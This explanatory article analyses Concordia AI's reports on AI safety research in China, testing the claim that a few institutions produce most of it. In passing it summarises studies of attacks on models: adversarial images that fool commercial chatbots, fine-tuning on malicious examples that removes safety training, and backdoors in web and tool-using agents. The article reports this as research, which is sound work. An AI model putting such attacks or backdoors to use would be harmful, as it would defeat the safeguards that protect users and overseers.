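# Concordia AI's State of AI Safety in China reports: how concentrated is the research?

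## Concordia AI and its October 2023 report

*State of AI Safety in China* is a survey of how Chinese officials, companies and scientists deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, published the first edition in English on 23 October 2023. It was about 160 pages long, and Concordia knew of no earlier attempt to map the field comprehensively. Concordia has since published more editions, the newest in July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

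The executive summary of the first edition does not contain the claim that most Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI comes from a few institutions, though people often cite the survey for it. They usually name Peking University, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. The claim may well be true. The summary gives a number of labs, "at least thirteen", but that number does not measure concentration, which here means the share of all papers that the busiest few labs produce.

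### Who wrote it, and why then

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI (安远AI in Chinese). He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2023), a biographical note from a Singapore conference on AI. He is also an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile on its site, still lists his organisation under an earlier name, Concordia Consulting, and credits him with the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter.

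Two of his staff, Jason Zhou and Kwan Yee Ng, wrote the second edition with him. Zhou had researched Chinese technology policy for the US-China Business Council in Beijing, according to DigiChina's *Jason Zhou*. Ng had worked at Peking University's institute for international and strategic studies, and Oxford Martin AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng* describes her job at Concordia as promoting international cooperation, including at the United Nations and the AI safety summits.

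Concordia AI is a social enterprise, a business with a declared public purpose. In the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, it described itself as independent and not affiliated with or funded by any government or political group. The second edition of the survey, Zhou, Ng and Tse's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), repeats this and discloses that Concordia has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The authors write that none of these dealings related to the report, but they do not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them runs a lab that the survey covers.

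Concordia also had a closer tie to Peking University, one of the universities in the popular claim. On 30 October 2023, a week after the survey came out, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) released *AI Alignment*, a long review of the field led from the university. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* reports that Tse, Ng and a third Concordia employee, Yawen Duan, were among the co-authors. Concordia's own staff were therefore publishing with one of the groups it surveyed. I would not make too much of this for the survey as a whole, since such contacts also help an organisation learn what is going on in the labs. It matters more for a list of "notable" labs, which depends on someone's judgement, than for a plain count of papers.

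The report's release date was linked to the first global AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Over the preceding summer, British experts and officials had argued about whether to invite China. In a podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Ng recalled that some influential people treated AI as a zero-sum contest and held that China did not care about the risks. Concordia publicly argued for inviting China. Tse told Carnegie Council that the survey's core aim was to inform foreigners, because Chinese specialists follow European AI law and OpenAI's safety work daily, while their counterparts abroad often know very little about China. His team expected to write about 50 pages and ended up with more than three times as many. China attended the summit, and the list of participants in the UK government's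 *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes Concordia AI under academia and civil society.

Concordia wanted to show sceptical foreigners that there was a community in China worth talking to. The thirteen labs support that case by showing that many labs are active, and Concordia did not need to establish which of them dominates.

### What counts as frontier AI safety

The survey covers "frontier" AI, a term the British summit also used. Zhou, Ng and Tse sort AI systems by how general they are and how much harm they could do, and they include two kinds. The first is highly capable general-purpose models, such as GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and anything more advanced. The second is narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as a model for bioengineering. They exclude GPT-3 as too weak and AlphaFold, a narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as low-risk. Ng told Carnegie Council that unemployment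 caused by AI was important but outside the survey's focus, and that military uses were somewhat outside Concordia's expertise.

English-speaking specialists distinguish AI safety, which concerns broad harm from accidents and misuse, from AI security, which concerns attacks on the AI systems themselves. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both. A Chinese paper or institute with that term in its title may therefore deal with protecting training data or preventing theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Zhou, Ng and Tse exclude these two subjects but include some that overlap with both safety and security, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks and the resistance of models to hostile inputs. Any count of Chinese safety labs depends on where this boundary is drawn.

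### Five chapters on policy and opinion

Technical research is one of the survey's six subjects. The findings on the other five, as Concordia summarised them in October 2023, were these:

- On domestic governance, China had built strong tools, such as a registry of algorithms and security reviews, which regulators were not yet using against frontier risks but could adapt for the purpose.
- On international governance, Beijing wanted AI to be a field of cooperation, as President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of that month showed, but clearly preferred to hold the talks under the United Nations.
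- Among experts, worry about frontier risks had gone from a rarity in 2016 to a common topic of debate in 2023.
- Companies and labs had been mostly passive in governing themselves, with general ethics principles from 2018 onwards and published tests that dealt mainly with truthfulness and toxic content.
- Data on public opinion were poor, and weakly suggested that most people thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms.

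### The research

Concordia judged that Chinese technical work on AI safety had become more advanced in just one year. It described "numerous" labs of varying focus and sophistication. It also said that a surge of preprints (papers released before peer review) from the thirteen was evidence of growing interest among scientists.

Much of the work concerned alignment, which Yang and colleagues define as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. The survey's summary uses an older term, "specification" research, for work on getting a system to pursue the goal its designers meant rather than a faulty version of it. Chinese labs working on this relied mostly on variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its standard form, people compare several answers from a model and mark the better ones. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and the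 first is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly.

Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab (PAIR) developed one such variant, "safe RLHF", which adds a constraint to keep the model from sacrificing harmlessness for a higher helpfulness score. The lab used it to train Beaver, a model based on Meta's LLaMA, and found that Beaver beat Alpaca, another LLaMA-based model, on measures of safety. PAIR also released OmniSafe, a free software library for safe reinforcement learning with guides for beginners. Concordia AI welcomed the lab's explicit focus on alignment but thought it unclear how promising safe RLHF was.

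While others refined RLHF, researchers at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tried a different method. They showed a model flawed answers, had it explain what was wrong with them, and used the explanations to teach it what to avoid. In their own tests on the small model Alpaca-7B, this worked better than RLHF. Concordia AI summarised the tests that autumn.

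Concordia rated Chinese work on robustness, a model's resistance to hostile or unusual inputs, as internationally notable. In one study of this kind, a team led by Tsinghua professor Zhu Jun tried to fool commercial chatbots that can read images, without access to their internals. The team computed small changes to images that misled models whose internals it could inspect, then showed the altered images to the commercial chatbots. The attack succeeded 22% of the time against Google's Bard, 26% against Bing Chat, 45% against OpenAI's GPT-4V and 86% against ERNIE Bot, made by the Chinese company Baidu.

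A team from Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara attacked the safety training of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Training the models on a hundred malicious examples, for one hour on a single graphics processor, made them produce harmful content while leaving them largely as useful as before. The team tested five model families, including InternLM, which Shanghai AI Lab develops.

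Several labs had done extensive work on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, particularly in computer vision. This is a strength, but its relevance to the survey's subject is uncertain. Vision models are often much smaller than the large language models that worried the summit's organisers, and methods that explain an image classifier do not necessarily work on a language model.

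The clearest gap was in evaluation, the testing of what models can do or tend to do. Chinese researchers had built safety tests for Chinese language models, but these did not focus on dangerous capabilities such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. CValues, a typical test from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University, scores a model on "safety", meaning how much harmful or risky content its answers contain, and on "responsibility", meaning whether it offers positive guidance and humane concern. The team tested ChatGPT and nine Chinese models, and ChatGPT scored highest on safety. A model could score perfectly on such a test and still explain how to culture a pathogen to someone who asked cleverly enough. Some researchers had noticed the gap. A review of evaluation methods from Tianjin University, released a week after the survey, covers tests for power-seeking and self-awareness.

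### The thirteen labs

The executive summary gives the number of labs and not their names. Seven of the names follow from the second edition, in which Concordia explained how it had revised the list:

- Peking University's PAIR
- Shanghai AI Lab
- Fudan University's natural language processing group
- Microsoft Research Asia
- Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Generative Artificial Intelligence Research Lab
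- Tsinghua University's Conversational AI group
- Tsinghua University's Foundation Model Research Center

The Fudan group includes several senior specialists in the robustness of language models. In September 2023 it published a review of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) and warned that very capable agents might one day try to seize control of the world. Huang Minlie, a Tsinghua professor, led the relevant work at both Tsinghua groups. By spring 2024, Microsoft Research Asia's contributions included a library of written safety rules that a model receives along with the user's request, and a test for misuse of AI in chemistry.

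The summary's only criteria for including a lab are the word "notable" and a period, the past year. It states no minimum number of papers and no rule for deciding which lab a joint paper belongs to. Zhou, Ng and Tse later wrote that their 2024 list had a "much higher bar for inclusion", which implies that the 2023 bar was low. Tse also told Carnegie Council that Concordia had consulted experts in China to make sure the survey was comprehensive. Consulting experts is a sensible way to avoid leaving out an important lab, but it doesn't measure how much each lab produces, and the summary doesn't give any lab's share of the papers.

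### From a list to a share

A list of notable labs shows little about how concentrated the research is. Suppose that Chinese groups wrote 100 safety papers in a year and that exactly thirteen labs wrote at least three, the minimum to count as notable. (All the figures are invented except the thirteen.) If each of the thirteen labs wrote three papers and smaller groups wrote the other 61, one or two each, the top three labs account for 9% of the papers. If ten of the labs wrote three papers each and the remaining three labs wrote the other 70, the top three account for 70%. The list is the same in both cases, but the popular claim is false in the first and true in the second.

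The total number of papers and the number from each lab would show how concentrated the research is. The phrase "at least thirteen" adds slightly to the uncertainty, because the list could be longer.

The popular claim is about institutions, but Concordia listed labs. The seven identifiable labs belong to only six institutions because Tsinghua has two. A university with several modest labs could produce a great deal of research without any one lab standing out, so even a full table of papers per lab would need adding up by university before anyone could compare it with the claim.

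The mistaken impression that Peking University and Tsinghua dominate Chinese AI safety research may come partly from facts about Chinese AI in general. In its coverage of the survey, the news outlet Sixth Tone noted that Beijing, where both universities are located, is home to almost half of China's large language models and is far ahead of other cities in AI researchers and papers. Those figures cover all AI work in the city, which has many universities and companies.

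Concordia's newsletter allows a rough check of the popular claim. The issue that followed the survey describes seven recent Chinese papers on technical safety. Peking University, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, the three institutions in that claim, led one each, or three of the seven. Tianjin University led two, Fudan one, and Huawei with its Hong Kong partner one. This is weak evidence because the sample is small and the editors chose the papers for interest and perhaps for variety. The tally also depends on whether only the leading institution gets credit. Fudan, for example, led one paper but also contributed to the Shanghai AI Lab study.

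## The May 2024 edition: counting papers and groups

The second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, a set of 107 slides, came out on 14 May 2024, less than seven months after the first. By then Concordia AI had built a database of papers and used a written rule to derive a list of research groups from it. The list had eleven "key" groups, compared with thirteen "notable" labs in the 2023 edition.

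### Which papers went in

Concordia collected preprints and papers that appeared between April 2023 and May 2024 and had a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors. Each paper had to be relevant to safety and study frontier models, primarily large models or AI models for scientific research. Concordia gave no numerical threshold for "substantial" in the slides and left the details to a guide in the database. Affiliates and collaborators helped curate the collection, and outside experts suggested improvements to the method.

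The restriction to frontier models probably shapes the results more than any other choice. Concordia wanted a clearly defined set of papers in which it could have high confidence, and it acknowledged that the restriction excluded many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. For example, Concordia would exclude a study showing that a sticker on a stop sign fools the small vision model in a car, even though this kind of robustness research has an obvious bearing on safety. It would also exclude a study that traces a behaviour through the internals of a small language model, even if the researchers mean to apply the method to larger ones later.

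The filter affects some subjects more than others. Researchers who test for dangerous capabilities need capable models, so most of their papers pass. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often prefer small models, because experiments on them are cheaper and easier to interpret. A university strong in this work could have a large safety programme but only a few papers in the database. A count without the filter might rank the institutions quite differently.

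Concordia then sorted the papers by research direction, with categories adapted from Dan Hendrycks, an American researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety. Besides alignment and robustness, the categories are these:

- Systemic safety covers broader risks that involve AI, such as cyberattacks and misuse in science, along with deepfake detection and watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-generated content).
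- Monitoring has three parts: evaluations that look for hazardous capabilities, interpretability, and a remainder that includes trojans (hidden triggers that switch a model to bad behaviour) and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

These categories overlap. A backdoor is much the same as a trojan, yet Concordia presents a study of backdoors under robustness. Every paper also counts once, whatever its importance, so a paper on a watermarking method counts as much as one that tests whether a model will help with chemical weapons.

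### From papers to groups

Concordia identified research groups from the last two or three names on each paper, which it called "anchor" authors. In computer science, the people who did most of the hands-on work are usually listed first and the head of the lab last, so Concordia presumed that the anchor authors had guided the research. It counted a group as a key research group if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on at least three papers in the database.

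This rule is a big improvement on "notable", since anyone with the same papers can apply it and get the same list. But it finds groups with at least one productive senior researcher, which are not necessarily the most productive groups. A lab with only three safety papers qualifies if one professor is an anchor author of all three, while a lab with eight does not qualify if four professors are each an anchor author of two different papers.

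Short author lists are a problem because everyone on a three-author paper, including a student, can be an anchor author. Joint papers matter more for concentration. In November 2023 alone, Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University released two joint preprints on language model alignment, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5*. If the final authors included senior people from both institutions, each preprint counted towards the threshold for both.

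### More papers, mostly on alignment

Concordia found an average of 6 frontier AI safety papers a month over the first seven months and nearly 15 a month over the last six. It took this increase as evidence that both the quantity and the relevance of Chinese safety research had risen substantially.

The growth in papers on frontier models is hard to dispute, but it may overstate the growth of interest in safety. Some of the increase probably comes from researchers who kept their topic but switched to larger models, as AI researchers everywhere were doing at the time. For example, a robustness specialist who attacked image classifiers in 2022 and chatbots in 2024 would add a paper to the database just by changing the target.

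Alignment was the most common direction. Researchers had moved beyond refining RLHF to questions such as how to align several AI agents that work together. Some had taken up "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. The Center for AI Safety included an unlearning paper from the Chinese technology company ByteDance in its list of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023.

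Evaluation had changed the most since the first edition, in which Concordia had found no Chinese tests focused on dangerous capabilities. Shanghai AI Lab had since released SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions for language models. More than 200 of the questions cover subjects such as biological and chemical harm, malware, critical infrastructure and psychological manipulation. Tianjin University's natural language processing lab had built OpenEval, which includes tests for power-seeking, self-awareness, willingness to cooperate with other AI systems and "reward myopia", a preference for quick rewards over larger ones later. These tests are a start, but a model's answers about power may differ from how it acts when it has tools and a goal.

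The backdoor study came from Peking University and WeChat AI, a research team at Tencent. The researchers tried several forms of backdoor on agents built from language models and had substantial success against agents that shop on the web or operate software tools. A backdoor is more worrying in an agent than in a chatbot because an agent can spend money or change files before anyone reads its output.

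Interpretability papers were scarce, which Concordia attributed partly to its filter, since much of this research uses models too small for the database. The slides are therefore evidence that few Chinese researchers were explaining how frontier models work, but not that China lacked interpretability research. One exception came from Peking University's Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab, where researchers found that they could read the status of beliefs from a language model's internal activations with a linear decoder, which is little more than a weighted sum. Concordia described the result as a sign of some "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what others believe. That may go too far, since a decoder can find information in a model that the model does not use.

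### The eleven groups

Ten of the eleven groups are certain, and the last row of the table is an inference.

| Institution | Key research group | On the 2023 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Conversational AI group and Foundation Model Research Center, counted as one | Yes, as two labs |
| Tsinghua University | Natural Language Processing Lab | No |
| Peking University | PAIR, together with the Center for AI Safety and Governance | Yes |
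| Peking University | Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab | No |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Generative Artificial Intelligence Research Lab | Yes |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | AI Security Lab | No |
| Shanghai AI Lab | The whole institute | Yes |
| Fudan University | Natural language processing group | Yes |
| Microsoft Research Asia | The whole lab | Yes |
| ByteDance | Responsible AI team | No |
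| Tianjin University (probable) | Natural Language Processing Laboratory | Yes, if listed |

Concordia added four groups in May 2024, and all four are among the ten, so the eleventh must have been on the 2023 list already. It is also not a company lab, because Concordia later counted two private company labs on the May list, and those can only be ByteDance's and Microsoft's. The Tianjin lab fits, and Concordia highlights two of its papers. A review of evaluation methods from Tianjin University in autumn 2023 would be a third.

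If that is right, eight of the eleven groups are in universities. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and contribute technical breakthroughs. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the think tank IAPS, points out that safety is not the lab's stated focus. The lab is also hard to compare with the other groups, because it is an entire institute with several teams, while each of the three universities at the top of the table has two separate labs on the list.

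Concordia found most of the groups in Beijing and Shanghai. Tsinghua, Peking University and the Beijing-based Microsoft Research Asia account for five, and Shanghai has four. ByteDance is on Concordia's list but not its map, because researchers based in the United States did the relevant work. Including ByteDance and Microsoft is defensible, but excluding both, which leaves nine groups, gives a better idea of how much safety research China could do without foreign firms or foreign offices.

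Peking University, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, the three institutions in the popular claim, together have five of the eleven groups. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which is usually missing from that claim, has two, as many as Peking University or Tsinghua.

### Why the list got shorter

The number of entries on Concordia's list fell from thirteen in 2023 to eleven in May 2024. Concordia dropped five labs, merged the two older Tsinghua entries because Huang Minlie led all the relevant work at both, and added four new entries. The lower total partly reflects the merger, so it doesn't by itself show that fewer groups were doing the research.

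Concordia said it dropped all five groups because they had too few relevant publications since 2023. Under the new rule, "relevant" meant work on frontier models, so a lab that specialised in small vision models could drop out without having done any less safety research. The stricter rule made the list shorter, but Concordia reported that the number of Chinese groups with an interest in AI safety was growing. By December 2024, 24 key groups met the same three-paper rule.

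The merger also shows how much the list depends on individual researchers. A group could disappear from a future list if one senior researcher moved or changed research topics.

### Honours as a stand-in for quality

A count of papers does not show their quality, so Concordia tried to assess it through the anchor authors' past achievements. It used two measures. One was a best-paper award or nomination, reported by the researchers themselves, at any of nine leading machine learning conferences. The other was a place on a list of the top 2% of scientists in each field, compiled at Stanford University from citation data up to the end of 2022. Researchers could qualify for the list based on their whole career or on 2022 alone.

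Six of the eleven groups had an anchor author with a best-paper award or nomination, and seven had one on the Stanford list. Eight had at least one of the two honours, so five had both. The groups with neither were Peking University's Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong's AI Security Lab and the eleventh group. Concordia concluded that the groups' future safety research was likely to be high quality.

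The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Concordia called the measures "incomplete and lagging", though standard in the field, and advised readers to judge the papers for themselves. The honours could be for work on any subject, and most of the citations must predate the safety papers, since the citation data end before the database begins. Citations also favour older scientists and crowded fields. A group scores if even one member has been honoured, which favours large groups. The figures do show that well-regarded scientists had taken up AI safety in China. This matters because a field that attracts only marginal researchers has trouble getting students and money.

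### How much did the eleven groups write?

Concordia describes the groups' combined output only as "a substantial portion" of the papers. Its monthly averages imply that the database held about 132 papers, with 42 from seven months at 6 a month and about 90 from six months at nearly 15. Both averages are rounded, so the true total could differ by several papers.

Each group needed at least three papers to qualify. If the eleven groups had written exactly three each and shared none, they would have produced 33 papers, or 25% of the total. Joint papers would lower that figure. A paper has at most three anchor authors, so it can normally count for at most three groups, and in theory 11 papers (8%) could have qualified all eleven groups. That much overlap is unrealistic, but the work of Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan suggests that a few shared papers are realistic.

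If the eleven groups wrote only 25% of the papers, the field would be widely scattered. The other 99 papers would have come from groups in which nobody was an anchor author of more than two. Since each paper has at least two anchor authors, that would take at least 99 different senior researchers. China has more than enough AI researchers for this, but it seems more likely that some of the eleven groups wrote well over three papers. The eleven needed 67 papers for a majority, or about six each in thirteen months, which is not unusual for a busy lab. So they could easily have written most of the papers, though Concordia did not say they did.

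A majority is harder to reach for Peking University, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. If their five groups in the table shared no papers, they wrote at least 15, or 11% of the total. To reach a majority on their own, these groups would have had to average more than 13 papers each, about one a month. Papers from other labs at the same institutions would also count. For example, Concordia highlights work from Tsinghua's Statistical AI and Learning Group and its Institute for AI Industry Research, neither of which is in the table.

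The slides describe about 24 papers individually, which allows a rough check. If each paper counts only for the Chinese institution that Concordia names first, Peking University and Fudan have four each, and Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and ByteDance have three each. The three institutions in the popular claim have 10 of the 24, or 42%, a large share but less than half. However, Concordia chose these papers to illustrate the range of research, and clearly did not choose them according to how much each group published. Neither of the two Tsinghua groups in the table has a paper among the 24, although each must have at least three in the database.

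## Later counts, from December 2024 to the 2026 edition

Between May and December 2024, the number of key research groups on Concordia AI's list rose from 11 to 24. Concordia reported the increase in an early 2025 newsletter article reviewing the previous year, after extending its database of frontier AI safety papers to mid-December. Most of the new groups were university labs, and the number of private company labs rose from two to five. The article doesn't name the groups, so it is unclear how many of the new ones belong to universities that already had a group on the list.

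Chinese institutions published about 18 frontier safety papers a month in 2024, up from about 7 a month in 2023. Most of the increase came around the turn of the year. Combined with the averages in the May edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, these figures imply about 10 papers a month in November and December 2023, 17 a month from January to April 2024 and 18 a month after that. Concordia thought interest might have levelled off after rising sharply in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

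### What the new papers covered

Alignment and robustness were still the main subjects. Interpretability remained a small part of the total, but its number of papers and its share both grew. Several teams looked for the parts of language models that matter for safety, such as particular neurons, layers or attention heads (components that determine which earlier words a model draws on). Someone who knows which parts make a model refuse harmful requests could monitor them for signs of an attack, or strengthen them. Concordia described these methods as similar to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal computations step by step.

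Some of this growth may come from researchers who switched to the smaller versions of Llama 2 from models too weak to pass Concordia's filter. These versions pass the filter, and their internals are still easy to study in a university lab.

Work on making models safer had spread beyond RLHF. Some researchers used unlearning to defend against jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Two studies were on preventing malicious fine-tuning, the kind of attack the Shanghai AI Lab team had carried out in 2023 with a hundred examples.

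Three papers dealt with the misuse of AI in science. One analysed the risks of AI agents that do scientific work, and the other two tested the safety of language models, one in chemistry and one across a range of scientific tasks. Concordia called all three strong examples of international collaboration. Such papers are hard to classify in a national count, and Concordia counts a paper with authors in several countries as Chinese only if it judges the Chinese contribution to be substantial.

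Agents were already a popular topic, and 17 papers from 2024 had "agent" in their titles. That is about 8% of the year's total, which is roughly 207 papers based on the monthly average. Concordia had also documented more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations in a separate database, and at least three government-backed institutions had published tests for frontier risks.

### Did more researchers specialise in safety?

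Concordia noted that the number of key groups had doubled while the number of papers per month held steady. It wrote that this "could indicate" that more Chinese researchers were making frontier AI safety a primary focus.

More groups may also have qualified in December 2024 because the database covered a longer period. It starts in April 2023, and it grew from 13 months of papers in May 2024 to more than 20 months in December. To qualify, a group needs a researcher who is an anchor author on three papers, and Concordia states no time limit. A professor who publishes one safety paper every six months has two papers after 13 months and three after 20, so the professor's group would be missing from the May list and appear on the December list with no change in its work.

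This effect could be large enough to explain the whole increase. If 77 senior researchers in 77 different groups each published safety papers at random times, averaging one every ten months, about 11 of them would have at least three papers after 13 months, and about 26 would after 20 and a half months. This calculation uses the Poisson distribution, the standard model for events at random times. The list in this example grows slightly more than Concordia's did, even though nobody becomes more interested in safety.

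The size of the database also supports the more mundane explanation. The monthly averages imply about 132 papers by May and about 270 by December, or one key group for every 12 papers in May and one for every 11 in December. Steady monthly output is consistent with this explanation too, because a database that never drops old papers keeps growing even when the publication rate is constant.

The objection depends on the lack of a stated time limit for the papers counted. If Concordia in practice counted only papers from the latest year, the rise to 24 would reflect a real change in activity. Otherwise, counting the groups that reached three papers in the 12 months before each date would be a better test. Even that number could rise just because the field was publishing more, so the most useful figure would be the proportion of active senior researchers who reached three papers.

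"Primary focus" is also a strong phrase for three papers in 20 months. The head of a large AI lab may co-author dozens of papers a year, so three on safety could be a small part of their work. To know whether safety had become a researcher's main subject, Concordia would have to compare their safety papers with their total output.

The 24 groups are still evidence that Chinese safety research was more than a series of one-off papers, because each has at least one senior researcher who returned to the subject at least twice. The rise from 7 papers a month to 18 is better evidence of growing activity, since covering a longer period doesn't by itself raise a monthly average.

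### The 2025 and 2026 editions

Concordia seems to have published another edition in 2025. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, cites a 2025 edition for its finding that Chinese regulators enforce AI rules in campaigns that are "selective and uneven". That finding has no bearing on the number of papers or groups.

Concordia AI released the next edition in July 2026, along with an interactive companion website. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), a news article from October, Concordia counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

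The June 2025 count is twice the monthly average for 2024, and the April 2026 count is more than three times that average. If Concordia counted papers as it had before, interest had not levelled off after all. In early 2025 Concordia expected research to keep its momentum, and perhaps accelerate if AI agents, robots or AI for science drew more attention.

The rise of 58% between June 2025 and April 2026 is less certain than the growth since 2024, because it is based on only two months. If papers came out at random and at a constant rate, two months with about this many papers would differ by 21 or more only about 3% of the time. But researchers tend to release preprints around major conference deadlines, which makes large differences between months more common. Averages over several months would show whether the rate of publication rose.

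A change in what counts as a frontier model could also affect the long-term comparison. By 2026 nearly every language model that safety researchers would choose to study was at least as capable as Llama 2, which had passed Concordia's filter in 2024. If Concordia kept the same threshold, its filter excluded far fewer papers than in 2023, which accounts for some of the growth. If it raised the threshold as models improved, research on language model safety grew even faster than the figures suggest.

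### Why only 28 groups?

The number of key groups seems low for the number of papers. If Concordia kept adding papers to the same database, and monthly output between the known figures never fell below the lower of them, the database would have held more than 750 papers by the end of April 2026. At the earlier ratio of one key group for every 11 or 12 papers, there would have been more than 60 groups, but Concordia listed 28.

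Under the 2024 rule, a group with three papers also qualifies permanently, unless Concordia merges it with another or reclassifies its papers. By April 2026 the database would have covered 37 months, so one paper a year would have been enough to qualify. It's unlikely that only four more groups qualified while the monthly number of papers tripled.

Concordia therefore probably changed the rule, for instance by counting only recent papers, requiring more papers or combining several labs into one group. EconoTimes uses the term "key research groups" without defining it. The comparison with June 2025 suggests a reporting period of about a year, which would fit a rule that counts only recent papers. The difference between 24 and 28 does not show growth of 17%, because the number of groups that would pass the old test may have risen much more.

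### Comparing the editions

The table compares the three editions with known figures to the review of 2024. A dash means that the source, which is EconoTimes for 2026 and Concordia's summary or article for the rest, lacks the information.

| Publication | Period covered | Rule for listing a group | Papers a month | Groups | University groups | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 edition | The past year | "Notable" research | — | At least 13 | At least 5 | — |
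| May 2024 edition | April 2023 to May 2024 | An anchor author with three papers | 6, later nearly 15 | 11 | Probably 8 | "A substantial portion" for all 11 groups |
| Review of 2024 | April 2023 to mid-December 2024 | An anchor author with three papers | 7 in 2023, 18 in 2024 | 24 | 15 to 18 | — |
| July 2026 edition | — | — | About 36 in June 2025, 57 in April 2026 | 28 | 20 | About 10% for Shanghai AI Lab |

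The range of 15 to 18 university groups is an inference. The May 2024 list probably had eight, and the December list had 13 more groups of all kinds. Three of those 13 were company labs and most were at universities, so seven to ten were new university groups if none of the original ones dropped out.

The monthly figures from May and December 2024 can be compared because they come from the same database and agree. Those from 2025 and 2026 are probably comparable enough to show that output grew a great deal. The numbers of groups cannot be compared from one row to the next, because either the rule or the length of the period changed every time.

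The proportion of groups at universities is safer to compare, since a stricter or looser rule affects both university groups and the total. It was probably 73% in May 2024, between 63% and 75% in December 2024, and 71% in the 2026 edition, so it stayed roughly the same while the field grew. EconoTimes calls this a "concentration" of groups at universities, but it is concentration in one kind of institution and not necessarily in a few universities, since the 20 groups could belong to 20 universities or to five.

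### One paper in ten

The figure for Shanghai AI Lab can support a claim about concentration because it is a share of all papers. It also shows how unequal the output of groups on a list can be. At the pace of April 2026, one paper in ten means five or six papers a month. A group needed only about half that many in 13 months to qualify for the May 2024 list.

We can infer more about the whole field from Shanghai AI Lab's share if no institution has a larger one. In that case, no institution has more than about 10% of the papers, so the top three have at most about 30%, and at least five institutions are needed to reach half. The top three could have much less, for example at most 14% if the leader has 10% and every other institution has 2% or less. Either way, the claim that Peking University, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab produce most of the research would be false.

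If Shanghai AI Lab is not the leader, the claim could still be true, but Peking University and Tsinghua would together need more than 40% of all papers, on top of the lab's 10%. At least one of them would need more than 20%, over twice the lab's share. That seems unlikely, since a university with such a large share would have been the more obvious one to report. It is possible, though, because Concordia lists groups and could rank Shanghai AI Lab first even if Tsinghua's labs together published more.

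Counting by co-authorship also gives institutions generous credit. A paper by nine people at Fudan and one at Shanghai AI Lab counts as much for the lab as a paper its staff wrote alone. Because a joint paper counts for every institution involved, the shares can add up to well over 100%. Dividing the credit for each joint paper among its institutions would lower Shanghai AI Lab's share, possibly by a lot, because the lab often works with universities. It would lower those universities' shares too, so the ranking might not change much.

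## Reception, and how outside evidence compares

Concordia AI is the main source on who read its 2023 survey. In the second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, it reported that Brian Tse shared the survey with other participants at the British summit and that his team briefed more than a dozen organisations on it. The organisations included two Washington think tanks (the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies), the Tony Blair Institute, Google DeepMind, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Concordia also listed coverage in Politico and Sixth Tone, and a recommendation from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter.

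A list of briefings shows who was willing to listen, but not whether anyone changed a policy or research plan afterwards, and any organisation would name its most impressive audiences. The access seems to have lasted. In October 2026, a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's headquarters, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), a news item based on a Politico report. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Kwan Yee Ng said that American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow its AI development if the United States did the same.

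### What readers took from the survey

Readers mostly used the survey as evidence that Chinese interest in AI safety was real and growing. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) cites it for a clear rise in interest over the previous year and for the finding that the Chinese state had not yet made a major investment in safety research. The introduction to a Carnegie Council podcast episode, also called *The State of AI Safety in China*, says that safety work in China is much more advanced than people generally realize. An essay on AI treaties instead cites the 2025 edition on how Chinese regulators enforce AI rules.

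EconoTimes came closer to addressing concentration in October 2026, when it reported Shanghai AI Lab's share of the papers and the number of key groups at universities. But it did not say that a few institutions produce most of the research.

The Sixth Tone article may help explain how people came to connect the popular claim with Concordia. It quotes Ding as saying that momentum was coming from labs and researchers, "especially at leading institutions such as Peking University and Tsinghua University", and then turns to Concordia's survey. A reader could easily remember the two universities and the survey together, although Ding was only giving examples and did not mention anyone's share of the papers. This is a guess, and it does not explain why the claim also names Shanghai AI Lab.

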